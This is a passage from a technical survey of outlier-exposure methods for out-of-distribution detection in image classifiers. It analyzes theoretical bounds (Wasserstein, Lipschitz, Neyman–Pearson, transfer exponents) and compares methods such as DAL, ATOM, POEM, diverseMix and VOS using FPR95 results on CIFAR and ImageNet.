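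| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 12.97 | 45.20 |
| OE, 10 epochs | 4.67 | 43.14 |
| OE, 50 epochs | 3.07 | 37.35 |
| DAL, 50 epochs | 2.68 | 29.68 |

In the main comparison, DAL improves on OE with its usual ten epochs by 1.99 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.46 points on CIFAR-100. Longer training alone accounts for most of the CIFAR-10 gain and 5.79 points of the CIFAR-100 gain. The remaining 7.67 points on CIFAR-100 seem to come from the search for worse outliers, since DAL without any search steps had an FPR95 of 36.47, close to that of OE with 50 epochs.

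On CIFAR-100, ordinary OE was only two points better than KNN+ on average, and it was worse on three of the five kinds of outlier, including house numbers. Surrogates that help on average can leave a detector worse on particular outliers than a good method that doesn't use surrogates. DAL's improvement was also uneven. FPR95 fell from 46.73 to 19.35 on house numbers but only from 16.30 to 16.05 on LSUN scenes. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and the closely related CIFAR-100 as outliers, FPR95 fell from 29.40 to 25.45. With larger ImageNet photographs as ID data, it fell by about two points on textures and on one collection of scenes, and rose slightly on photographs of plants and animals.

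The experiments give less support to the explanation in terms of ρ. In one series on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 34.03 at ρ = 0.01, 30.43 at ρ = 1, 33.75 at ρ = 10 and 96.58 at ρ = 100. The collapse at ρ = 100 fits the predicted harm from a large radius. But FPR95 was almost the same at 0.01 and 10, although the bound would predict a much smaller benefit at 0.01. One possible reason is that DAL enforces ρ only indirectly, by adjusting γ, so the actual displacements may have been much larger than 0.01. Small differences in this series also mean little, because ρ = 10 gave 33.75 here but 29.68 in the main experiment.

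### The Lipschitz constant of a deep network

The distance term limits the error only if L times W is small. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant L is NP-hard, so researchers bound it instead. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound, and the steepest slope found at sampled inputs gives a lower bound.

The guaranteed limit can be far above the measured value. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a limit of 733 and a measured value of 2.25. For ResNet50, a common 50-layer network, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude. The product grows exponentially with depth. For each residual block, the repeated unit of networks like ResNet50, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026)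 gives a limit of 1 plus the constant of the block's learned part. If that constant is 1 in each of sixteen blocks, the total limit is 2^16 = 65,536. Tighter certified methods exist, but one of them failed on networks with as few as five layers in the tests of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025).

Khromov and Singh argue that the steepest slope measured at the training points is much closer to the true maximum than the guaranteed limit is. In a two-dimensional example, the measured slope was 135.8, a dense search of the whole region found 144.2, and the guaranteed limit was 389.1. This makes the smaller numbers more credible, but a slope measured near the training data does not bound the slope in the regions between surrogates and unseen outliers.

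Even the true constant L is too large in pixel space for the bound to be useful. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OE that correctly had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to make it overconfident. Suppose a change of size r can raise the loss from near zero to a level t at which the detector accepts the outlier. Then L is at least about t/r, and LW is at least about t whenever W is r or more. Here r is 1% of the largest possible distance between two images, so the bound can't rule out missing the test outliers unless they are, on average, almost indistinguishable from surrogates.

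Training can flatten the loss near surrogates. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein passed an interval for every pixel through the network's layers to compute a guaranteed upper limit on its confidence within a small distance of each surrogate. They then trained the network to lower this limit. Their model's confidence was provably below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of the chimpanzee photograph, where a uniform prediction would be 10%. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) later combined such guarantees with detection about as good as OE's. These certificates replace the Lipschitz assumption with a proof, but only for outliers that look almost the same as the certified image.

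### Input space and feature space

Measuring distance between features makes the constant much easier to control. The loss then depends on the features only through the last layer and the softmax. If DAL measures movement by the sum of absolute changes in the features, L is less than the largest difference between any two classes' weights on the same feature. A builder can read this number off the trained network. If no feature's weights differ by more than 0.5, then L is below 0.5, as in the worked example. (Doubling every feature and halving the weights would halve L and double W, so only their product matters.)

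But W must then also be a distance between features, which the distance between images doesn't determine. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant M, the distance between features can be up to M times the distance between images, so we again have to bound a deep network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when the search takes place in feature space, their theorem applies only there.

Another gap between the theorem and the method is that the theorem treats P_aux, P_test and the distance between them as fixed while the learner picks a network. If training also changes the feature extractor, the features of both surrogate and test outliers move. Training might push surrogates away from ID data in feature space while leaving some test outliers among the ID data, which would increase W. The theorem applies directly if only the last layer changes. In that setting, DAL still lowered FPR95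 on CIFAR-100 from OE's 50.09 to 43.37, but lost most of its advantage over KNN+.

Some displacements in feature space may not correspond to any real image. The bound still holds, because including them can only raise the worst case. But training the network to handle outliers that can't occur may reduce its performance on ID data.

### The distance to unseen outliers

Estimating W requires samples from both distributions, and an OE learner has none from the test outliers. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) uses the same kind of worst-case training for data whose distribution changes between training and use, but its learner can estimate the distance because it has unlabeled data from the new distribution. Wang and colleagues chose ρ using data held out from the ID and surrogate sets. They could use this data to check whether training still works at a given radius,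 but not whether that radius reaches the test outliers.

A sample might not be enough either. The result that Redko and colleagues use to relate the estimated distance to the true one requires a sample size that grows faster than (1/ε)^(d+2), where ε is the error in W and d is the number of dimensions. For an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions, the required sample size is more than 10^12 times a constant, and image networks usually have hundreds of features.

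Distance has some bearing on which outliers a detector catches. In the 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, OE improved detection of most kinds of outlier tested, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. Yet a larger distance doesn't always mean a harder outlier. In the earlier half-plane example, the surrogates were scattered around (3, 0). The detector catches the outliers at (10, 0), which are about 7 units from the surrogates, but misses those at (−3, 0), which are about 6 units away. W measures how far the surrogates have to move, but not whether they move toward the ID data or away from it.

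### Comparison with domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. Its classical bound, from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, has three terms:

error on new data ≤ error on training distribution + ½ · divergence + J

J is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class can have on the two distributions. The divergence is twice the largest difference between the distributions in how often two rules from the class disagree. If the class has finite VC dimension, unlabeled samples from both distributions are enough to estimate the divergence.

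*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the divergence term with 2KW, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the predictors. The bound includes the factor of 2 and the term J because the correct label can vary from input to input, so the proof compares the learned predictor with a second one that does well on both distributions. For outliers, the correct answer is always a uniform prediction, so Wang and colleagues need only one Lipschitz constant and no J. Their first term still includes the difficulty that J represents, since it is high if no network can be both confident on ID data and uncertain on surrogates.

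Shen and colleagues consider the Lipschitz assumption mild because, they argue, regularizing a network's weights keeps K from becoming too large. Khromov and Singh's measurements make this doubtful for networks trained without explicit control of K. In one small network, both the measured and the guaranteed value of K grew more than sixtyfold during training.

The classical divergence depends on the hypothesis class, which can make it more informative than W. For outliers, it is enough to compare how much of each distribution a rule accepts:

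miss rate on test outliers ≤ miss rate on surrogates + largest difference in the share accepted

In the half-plane example, consider only rules with a false-alarm rate below 50%. Any such rule that accepts (10, 0) also accepts at least half the surrogates, so the largest difference is at most 0.5. A detector that misses fewer than half the surrogates must then miss less than 100% of the outliers at (10, 0), and since these all lie on one point, it catches all of them. For the outliers at (−3, 0), the difference can reach 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound therefore ranks the two cases correctly, while W ranks them in the wrong order.

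But for flexible classes, this kind of bound is often useless. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) considers a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs that all have a red pixel in the top left corner, then tested on photographs with a yellow pixel there. If the class is flexible enough to contain rules that depend on that pixel, the divergence is at its maximum, even though nobody would expect the classifier to fail. The Wasserstein distance in pixel space is tiny here, but it becomes large if the photographs also differ in many other irrelevant ways.

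Aaronson and colleagues propose a condition for cases where the correct rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features. The training and test distributions need to match only on those features, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. For outlier detection, P_aux and P_test could then differ arbitrarily in features that neither rule uses. But they must match on the features the learned rule uses, even if the correct rule doesn't use them. If every surrogate has a compression artifact that ID images lack, a detector can separate the training data perfectly by using the artifact, and it will then miss test outliers that don't have it.

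## Diverse, near-boundary and synthetic outliers

The bounds so far assume a fixed surrogate distribution P_aux, but someone training a detector can choose images from a large web collection, blend them or generate new ones. Researchers variously claim that training outliers should be diverse, that they should closely resemble ID data, and that artificial outliers can replace collected ones or improve on them. Most methods combine at least two of these ideas, so it is hard to tell which one caused a good result.

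### Outliers on a line

Suppose ID data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, outliers can fall anywhere above 1, and each rule accepts numbers below some cut-off. With plenty of ID data, every cut-off between 1 and the smallest surrogate outlier fits the training examples.

If m surrogates are drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length L that starts at 1, the gap between 1 and the smallest surrogate is on average L/(m + 1). Reducing this average to 0.1 takes 99 surrogates if the interval runs from 1 to 11, but only nine if it runs from 1 to 2. If all the surrogates fall between 5 and 6, the gap is at least 4 however many there are, and the detector may accept every outlier between 1 and 5.

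Only the nearest surrogate matters here. Discarding the other 98 leaves the same range of cut-offs, so selection adds no information if the learner could use the whole pool. It can still save training time, and it helps a learner that is influenced by easy outliers. For example, a crude learner might put the cut-off midway between the mean of the ID data and the mean of the surrogates. With surrogates from 1 to 11, the means are 0.5 and 6, so the cut-off is 3.25 and the detector misses 22.5% of surrogates. Keeping only the nearest tenth of the surrogates moves the cut-off to 1, which separates them perfectly from the ID data, but keeping only the nearest hundredth moves it to 0.775, and the detector flags 22.5% of ID data.

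A near surrogate also constrains the boundary only on its own side. Suppose outliers can fall below 0 as well, and each rule accepts an interval. A surrogate at 1.1 fixes the right end almost exactly and leaves the left end unconstrained, so the detector catches an outlier at 2 but may accept one at −5. Surrogates at −3 and 4 constrain both ends loosely, so the detector catches the outlier at −5 but may accept the one at 2.

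### Selecting hard outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, analyze a model in which near outliers reduce the amount of ID data needed. ID data follow a Gaussian in d dimensions, with an unknown center and a standard deviation of σ in every direction. When d is large, nearly all ID points lie about σ√d from the center. Test outliers can have any distribution whose samples almost never fall closer to the center than σ√d + σg, where g sets the margin. (The full model also allows adversarial changes to the outliers.) Each detector classifies the points inside a ball as ID.

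The main difficulty is locating the center to within about σg. The mean of n ID examples is off by about σ√(d/n), so ID data alone are enough once n reaches about d/g², ignoring constants and logarithms. With surrogates on a sphere that surrounds the ID data, about d/g⁴ ID examples are enough. The mean can then be off by σg², but the learner can move the ball within that range until no surrogate falls inside it. With d = 256 and g = 2, the surrogates lower the number of ID examples needed from 64 to 16.

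The guarantee requires about e^(Cg⁴) surrogates for some constant C, which is about 9 million when g = 2, even with C = 1. Far fewer are enough if they are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere. Chen and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile because outliers are easier to obtain than labeled ID data.

The second version of the model has a messier pool, which makes selection necessary. A small share of the pool lies on the sphere, another small share is really ID data, and most of it is far away. The far outliers fit good and bad centers equally well, and the hidden ID data count against the correct center. The learner therefore keeps only items whose distance from its rough estimate of the center falls within a band around the sphere's radius, and d/g⁴ ID examples are again enough. This result supports discarding the closest items as well as the farthest. It also assumes surrogates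 on every side of the ID data, so the useful outliers in this model are both varied and near.

The practical algorithm, ATOM, uses a classifier with a background class. Before each epoch, it scores 400,000 random images from the pool, sorts them from least to most outlier-like, skips the first fraction q of the list and trains on the next 100,000. It also perturbs half of each batch to make the outliers harder to recognize. In the 2020 experiments, using selected rather than random outliers, with the same perturbations, lowered FPR95 from 51.50 to 32.30 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.65 to 1.69 on CIFAR-10.

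### Sampling possible boundaries

A network's scores can be wrong about where the boundary lies, especially early in training, and selection based on them may then keep returning to the wrong outliers. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, instead maintain a probability distribution over possible boundaries. Each epoch has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a weight vector w from this distribution and computes w·φ(x) for 400,000 surrogates, where φ(x) are the network's features. The result estimates the log-odds that x is an outlier, so it is zero on the boundary.
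2. It selects the 50,000 surrogates with values closest to zero.
3. The network trains on ID data and the selected surrogates, with the energy loss.
4. Bayesian linear regression updates the distribution of w from the new features, using a target of 3 for surrogates and −3 for ID data (probabilities of about 95% and 5%).

This is a form of Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using the best known one. While the boundary is uncertain, successive draws differ and select outliers from different places, so POEM's outliers have some variety as well as being close to the boundary. POEM also skips surrogates that look clearly ID, because their log-odds are far below zero.

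In their 2022 experiments, Ming and colleagues compared this procedure with ATOM's greedy selection. Both methods used a background class and no adversarial perturbations. Sampling lowered FPR95 from 4.38 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10 and from 19.96 to 17.11 on CIFAR-100. With the energy loss, POEM reached 15.14 on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.25 for random outliers. Training on three times as many random outliers lowered the 19.25 only to 19.19.

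Their theorem gives much weaker support for selection. It assumes that ID data and surrogates follow Gaussians centered at μ and −μ, and that test outliers have the same distribution as surrogates. The detector is a plane through the midpoint, perpendicular to the difference between the average ID example and the average surrogate. The theorem's upper bound on the error rates falls as the selected surrogates get closer to the boundary.

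But the theorem doesn't compare selected surrogates with random ones, so the case for POEM rests on its experiments. In this model random surrogates are better, because surrogates on the boundary have no component in the direction of μ and only add noise to the estimated direction. With 900 dimensions, 50 examples of each kind and μ of length 3σ, random surrogates give an error rate of about 1.7%, while surrogates exactly on the boundary give about 9%. The crude learner on the line benefited from selection because it had to find the cut-off, which is fixed in advance here.

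### What the diversity theorem establishes

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) divide outliers into semantic groups, such as image classes. They call one outlier set more diverse than another if it covers all of the other's groups and at least one more. A set of 100 kinds of animal and a set of 100 kinds of vehicle can't be compared under this definition, because neither covers the other's groups.

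Their bound on a detector's test error is a sum of several terms, including the detector's training error and a measure of how flexible the hypothesis class is. The important term is the shift error, which is the largest disagreement on test data between any rule ideal for the training data and a rule ideal for the test data. Adding a group of outliers can only shrink the set of rules ideal for the training data, so the shift error can't increase. If the other terms are negligible or unchanged, the upper bound is no higher for the more diverse set.

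In the five-cell example with E outliers, a few surrogates in E would lower the shift error by excluding the rules that accept E. Surrogates in a sixth cell where no test outliers fall would not change that error.

The theorem compares upper bounds on error, and the detector with the smaller upper bound can still have the larger error. For example, a detector with an upper bound of 40% may have an error of 5%, while one with an upper bound of 30% has an error of 10%. The shift error describes the worst rule that fits the training data, but a trained network might extrapolate much better.

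The proof also needs a class of networks that can approximate any rule. Such a class can fit any labels on any finite training set, so the complexity term in the bound doesn't shrink as the training set grows, and the bound gives no absolute guarantee.

The theorem also does not account for the fact that, with a fixed number of surrogates, adding groups leaves fewer examples of each. If test outliers come from one of k groups that are equally common among the surrogates, the factor B in the density-ratio bound is k. Adding groups makes it less likely that the test outliers' group is missing, but it weakens the bound for groups already included.

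### Mixing outliers

Collecting more kinds of outlier is expensive, so Yao and colleagues create new ones by blending pairs from the existing set:

new outlier = b · x_i + (1 − b) · x_j

Ordinary mixup, a common way to augment training data, draws b from a fixed symmetric distribution. Their method, diverseMix, favors whichever of the two outliers the current network considers more ID-like. If the outliers' scores are S_i and S_j, the average value of b is

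exp(S_i/T) / (exp(S_i/T) + exp(S_j/T))

The CIFAR experiments use T = 10, so an outlier that scores 11 points above its partner contributes 75% of the blend on average.

The theoretical case for blending assumes that a sufficiently even blend of outliers from two groups belongs to neither. Yao and colleagues conclude that blending adds new groups, and they apply the diversity theorem. But the proof doesn't ensure that a blend is still an outlier. On the line, the midpoint between surrogates at −3 and 4 is 0.5, in the middle of the ID data. This is less likely with photographs, because a half-transparent mixture rarely looks like an ordinary picture, though it may not look like a real outlier either. A blend also always lies between the two outliers it combines, so mixing the surrogates at −3 and 4 can't produce an outlier at −5.

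The experiments suggest that diversity explains only part of the gain. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 16.30 without mixing, 12.56 with ordinary mixup and 8.51 with diverseMix. About half the improvement therefore came from favoring ID-like outliers, which is closer to hard-outlier selection than to diversity.

The paper also tested changes that don't create new kinds of object. Random noise and blanked-out patches made detection worse, as the diversity explanation predicts. The results for random color changes are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different figures for CIFAR-100, 24.36 and 14.47. The 14.47 figure is better than no mixing and slightly worse than ordinary mixup.

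### Outliers made from ID data

*VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) creates outliers as features, so it needs no outlier dataset and doesn't have to generate images. It assumes that the features of each ID class follow a Gaussian, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance. It estimates these from recent training examples, draws random points from each Gaussian and keeps only those with a density below a small threshold. These points serve as outliers in a binary loss based on the energy score.

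VOS's virtual outliers lie close to the ID data on all sides. In 1,000 dimensions, most points drawn from a standard Gaussian are about 31.6 units from its center, and the farthest of 10,000 is only about 8% farther out. The virtual outliers thus resemble the sphere of surrogates in Chen and colleagues' model.

VOS relies on an assumption about the shape of the class features instead of on broad coverage of possible outliers. If the features of each class are Gaussian, the virtual outliers are distributed exactly like the rarest ID data, and the detector learns to flag the edge of each class. This catches real outliers if their features fall beyond that edge and the detector also flags points farther out. It fails if the network maps an outlier to the middle of a class, as it might when the outlier differs from that class only in ways that don't matter for classification.

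Du and colleagues tested VOS on object detection, with objects from the PASCAL VOC dataset as ID data and MS-COCO images as outliers. VOS had an FPR95 of 47.53, compared with 56.89 for the energy score of an ordinary detector and 60.93 for training on artificial images from a generator, the approach of Lee and colleagues. Artificial features therefore worked better than artificial images in this experiment, but none of the detectors was trained on real outliers, so we can't tell how either method compares with using a good surrogate set.

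### Extrapolating from real outliers

DivOE (diversified outlier exposure), a 2023 method, starts from collected surrogates. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adding adversarial perturbations to outliers, which means changing each one in a direction that raises the network's loss. DivOE changes the images, whereas DAL's worst-case search makes similar changes to features.

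Unlike mixing, this can produce outliers that don't lie between existing ones. But the changes tend to move outliers toward what the network takes for ID data, because the loss on an outlier rises as the network becomes more confident. Instead of assuming coverage, the method assumes that a slightly altered outlier is still an outlier, and that the outliers that fool the network now resemble those it will meet later. A large enough change could break the first assumption by turning an outlier into a member of an ID class.

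### Comparing the claims

Yao and colleagues' 2024 comparison includes most of these methods. All the detectors use the same architecture, and any training outliers come from a version of ImageNet with small images. The table gives the mean FPR95 over six kinds of test outlier.

| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | random | 9.66 | 19.54 |
| Energy training | random | 4.62 | 19.25 |
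| ATOM without perturbations | hardest | 4.00 | 18.77 |
| POEM | near sampled boundaries | 2.54 | 15.14 |
| DivOE | extrapolated | 11.41 | 18.91 |
| diverseMix | blended | 1.92 | 8.51 |

DivOE shows no clear advantage over outlier exposure with random surrogates. diverseMix has the best averages, but its lead over POEM depends on a single test set of small patches cropped from scene photographs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, POEM's released model misses 49.85% of these patches and diverseMix misses 8.16%. On the other five test sets, POEM misses an average of 4.5% and diverseMix 8.6%. POEM is also ahead on those five sets with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

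Yao and colleagues tested variety more directly by changing the surrogate set itself. When they cut the set to a tenth of its size but kept all 1,000 classes, performance stayed fairly stable. When they then reduced the number of classes to as few as 100 without changing the number of images, every method they tested became significantly worse. Variety evidently mattered more than quantity here. But removing classes probably also removes some that resemble the ID classes, so the test doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of closeness.

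Results on larger photographs are consistent with the idea that near outliers fix the boundary locally. The ID data were 200 ImageNet classes, and the surrogates were the other 800, which are fairly similar to them. Compared with a plain classifier, outlier exposure lowered FPR95 for near outliers from 70.35 to 59.12 but left it practically unchanged for far ones (54.51 and 54.95). Compared with outlier exposure, diverseMix's blending lowered FPR95 for far outliers to 48.58 and left it almost the same for near ones, at 59.81.

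The most recent theory gives some support for using varied outliers. Lau and colleagues' 2025 guarantee applies when part of the training set is spread over the whole input space, although it doesn't show that training on near outliers would do worse. Shen and colleagues change what the network learns from outliers, not how the outliers are chosen. Their method fits one low-dimensional subspace to ID features and another to surrogate features, then scores an input by how much better the first subspace reconstructs it than the second. An outlier unlike any surrogate may fit neither subspace well, so variety probably still matters.

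### When the nearest outliers are ID data

The hardest outliers in a pool may be hard because they are mislabeled. Suppose 4,000 of 400,000 candidate images (1%) belong to ID classes. A random selection of 100,000 would contain about 1,000 of them, but the 100,000 hardest would probably include all 4,000.

One can measure the harm with ATOM's parameter q, the share of the hardest images to skip. The table shows FPR95 in the 2020 experiments, which used 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool.

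| Hardest images skipped | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 12.5% | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 50% | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

For house numbers, which the pool hardly contains, the hardest outliers work best. For CIFAR, skipping some of the hardest images helps, because the CIFAR images originally came from this pool and Chen and colleagues didn't remove every near-duplicate. When they switched to an ImageNet pool with far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none was best for all three datasets. The right amount to skip is hard to find without the test outliers. Using validation data, Chen and colleagues chose to skip 50% for CIFAR-100, although 12.5% would have worked better.

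Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, discard the kind of uncertain images that POEM selects. They study pools that are known to contain ID classes, and sort the images into three groups by energy score. Images that look clearly ID join the labeled data under their predicted class, images that look clearly abnormal become training outliers, and the rest are left out of training. The method still beat earlier ones on two benchmarks with such pools.

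## When different outliers call for the same detector

Selecting, blending and synthesizing outliers all change where P_aux puts its probability, usually to bring the surrogates closer to the test outliers or to the edge of the ID data. This closeness isn't always necessary, because two very different outlier distributions can have the same best detector. A builder who finds that detector using one distribution has also found it for the other.

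### The Neyman–Pearson problem

The Neyman–Pearson problem from earlier, finding the fewest misses under a false-alarm limit a, takes its name from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Their lemma solves it for a learner that knows both distributions and can use any rule. The best rule flags x if

P_test(x) / P_in(x) ≥ t

with t chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly a.

Flagging an input x catches P_test(x) of the outliers but also flags P_in(x) of the in-distribution data, and the in-distribution total can't exceed a. The best rule therefore starts with the inputs where the ratio P_test(x)/P_in(x) is highest and continues until it reaches that limit. For the C–D outliers in the five-cell example, the rule flags D first because P_in(D) = 0. C comes next, with a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, while A and B contain no outliers. With a = 0.1, the best rule flags C and D.

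The proof compares this rule with any other rule that respects the limit. The inputs that only this rule flags have at least t times as much outlier probability as ID probability, while those that only the other rule flags have less than t times as much. This rule also flags at least as much ID probability as the other, so it catches at least as many outliers.

Some limits on the false-alarm rate can't be met exactly without randomizing. In the five cells, a rule can have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% only if it flags a random half of the inputs in C. Kalan and Kpotufe avoid this by assuming that some threshold has a false-alarm rate equal to the limit.

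A learner with surrogates can estimate only P_aux/P_in. This ratio is 0 in cell A, 1/3 in B, 4 in C and infinite in D. The values differ from those for the C–D outliers, but C and D still have the highest ratios, so with a = 0.1 both problems have the same solution.

### Outliers that share a best rule

Scott (2019), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, proved a general result of this kind. It assumes that an input's probability of being an outlier in the training data is a strictly increasing function of its probability of being an outlier when the detector is in use. Both probabilities then rank inputs in the same order, and the best rule depends only on that order and on where the cutoff falls. Scott calls a criterion "immune" to a change of distribution if the change leaves its best rule the same.

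Scott's own criterion limits the share of all inputs, not just ID inputs, that the detector flags. The learner estimates the order from labeled training data and then sets the threshold on unlabeled inputs from the new distribution. With a limit of 5% and 10,000 recent inputs, it flags roughly the 500 that look most like outliers. The result allows new inputs to be far more common than training data in some regions, but it assumes that none fall where there is no training data, so it doesn't cover cell E.

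Kalan and Kpotufe return to the false-alarm limit, where ID examples set the threshold, and weaken Scott's condition. For a given a, they require only that some threshold on P_test/P_in flag the same region as the surrogates' best rule. The two ratios can order the inputs inside that region differently, and likewise the inputs outside it.

Suppose one-dimensional ID data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and surrogates follow N(3,1). The logarithm of P_aux/P_in is 3x − 4.5, which rises with x, so the best rule flags everything above a cut-off. The ID data determine the cut-off, which is 1.645 when a = 5%. For outliers from N(μ,1), the corresponding logarithm is μx − μ²/2, which also rises with x for every positive μ, so all these outlier distributions have the same best rule. The surrogates determine only which side of the cut-off to flag.

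| Test outliers | Distance from surrogates | Miss rate with cut-off 1.645 | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 0 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| N(1.5,1) | 1.5 | 56% | 56% |
| N(9,1) | 6 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| N(−3,1) | 6 | almost 100% | 8.8% |

The outliers around 9 and −3 are equally far from the surrogates, so the Wasserstein bound is the same for both and can't rank them, just as it couldn't rank the two cases in the half-plane example. Yet the detector misses about one in ten trillion of the outliers around 9 and all but about two in a million of those around −3. The density-ratio bound can't rank them either, because P_test/P_aux is unbounded in both cases.

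The outliers around 1.5 are much closer to the surrogates, and the surrogate-trained rule is still the best possible for them at this false-alarm limit. But it misses 56% of them because they overlap heavily with ID data. When surrogates and real outliers have the same best rule, training on real outliers wouldn't improve on that rule, but the detector can still be poor.

The agreement depends on fixing the false-alarm limit. In ordinary classification, with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, the best boundary is halfway between the two means, at 1.5 for the surrogates and 4.5 for the outliers around 9. For those outliers, a boundary at 1.5 gives an error rate of 3.3%, almost all of it from false alarms, compared with about 0.0003% at 4.5.

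The condition for sharing a rule is stricter in more dimensions. Suppose ID data follow a standard Gaussian and surrogates have the same shape around another center. The best rule then measures how far an input lies in the direction of that center, and test outliers share this rule only if their center lies in exactly the same direction. If both centers are 3 units from the ID mean, the best rule for the test outliers misses 8.8% of them. The surrogates' rule misses 17% if the two directions are 30 degrees apart and 56% if they are 60 degrees apart.

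More varied surrogates can help a detector catch outliers in a direction the original surrogates didn't cover, but they can also make it miss more outliers elsewhere. If half the surrogates in the one-dimensional example are around 3 and half around −3, the best rule flags everything below −1.96 or above 1.96. It misses 15% of the outliers around −3 instead of nearly all of them. But its miss rate rises from 8.8% to 15% for outliers around 3, and from 56% to 68% for those around 1.5, because half the allowed false alarms now come from the other side.

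So far we have described the best rule for known distributions, but a learner has to find that rule from a sample. At x = 9, the surrogates' ratio is about 6 billion, so the ideal detector flags that input. But only about one surrogate in 3.5 million exceeds 8, while 84% of the outliers around 9 do. A learner restricted to cut-offs will flag 9 if it flags 3, but a learner that can use any rule has almost no examples near 9 and needs some other reason to flag inputs there.

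### How the equivalence breaks down

Surrogate and test outliers with the same mean can require different detectors if their variances differ. Suppose surrogates follow N(1.5,1), for which the best cut-off is again 1.645, and test outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. The ratio P_test/P_in peaks near 1.5 and falls off on both sides. At the same false-positive rate, the best rule for the test outliers flags inputs between 1.32 and 1.71 and misses 5% of them. The surrogates' rule flags everything above 1.645 and misses 93%.

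Coverage is good in this case. The density ratio P_test/P_aux is never above 10, so surrogates are plentiful wherever test outliers fall. The problem is that surrogates are also plentiful elsewhere, and the detector trained on them uses its budget on inputs above 1.71, where these test outliers are rare. The outliers around 9 are the opposite case, since their density ratio is unbounded but their best rule is the same as the surrogates'. Good coverage and a shared best rule can therefore each occur without the other.

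A change of variance can also be harmless. If surrogates follow N(3,1) and test outliers have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the best rule for the test outliers flags inputs between 1.645 and about 6.36. This differs from the surrogates' rule only above 6.36, where almost no inputs fall.

Disjoint supports cause a different difficulty. As with cell E, the surrogates' problem has no single solution where neither ID data nor surrogates fall. An example adapted from Kalan and Kpotufe makes the cost concrete:

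- The ID density is a triangle over the numbers from −2 to 2, with its peak at 0.
- Surrogates are uniform between 1 and 2.
- Test outliers are uniform between 4/3 and 8/3, so half of them lie beyond all the training data.

With the false-alarm limit a = 1/32, one solution of the surrogate problem flags only the numbers between 1.5 and 2, and another flags everything above 1.5. (The paper gives the limit as 1/16, but a cut-off at 1.5 has a false-alarm rate of 1/32.) Both rules catch half the surrogates, but the first misses 62.5% of the test outliers and the second misses 12.5%.

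Kalan and Kpotufe restrict the rules to those that flag every input where the ID density is zero, which removes the worse of these two solutions. Under this restriction, their condition for a shared rule is necessary as well as sufficient. The restriction requires knowing where ID data can fall. It has no effect in the Gaussian example, since a Gaussian density is never zero.

### The transfer exponent

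Two sets of surrogates can have the same best rule as the test outliers, yet that rule may be much faster to learn from one set than from the other. The speed depends on how much a mistake that harms detection of test outliers also increases error on the surrogates.

Let h_S be the best rule for the surrogates within the hypothesis class. If several rules tie, it is the one that misses the most test outliers. The excess miss rate of another rule is the amount by which its miss rate is higher than that of h_S, or zero if it isn't higher. Kalan and Kpotufe call ρ an outlier transfer exponent if, for some constant C,

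(excess miss rate on test outliers)^ρ ≤ C · (excess miss rate on surrogates)

for every rule in the class whose false-alarm rate is at most slightly above a. (This ρ has nothing to do with the radius ρ in the Wasserstein bound.)

Suppose C = 1 and a rule's miss rate on surrogates is 1 percentage point higher than that of h_S. Its miss rate on test outliers can then exceed that of h_S by at most 1 percentage point if ρ = 1, 10 points if ρ = 2 and 32 points if ρ = 4. When ρ is small, a rule that is nearly optimal on surrogates is also nearly as good as h_S on test outliers.

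The density-ratio bound is a special case of the inequality, which holds with ρ = 1 and C = B if h_S misses no surrogates and P_test is at most B times P_aux. But ρ can be 1 even when B is infinite. For cut-offs in the Gaussian example, with surrogates around 3, ρ is 1 both for the outliers around 9, where C is about 1.1, and for those around 1.5, where C is about 2.5.

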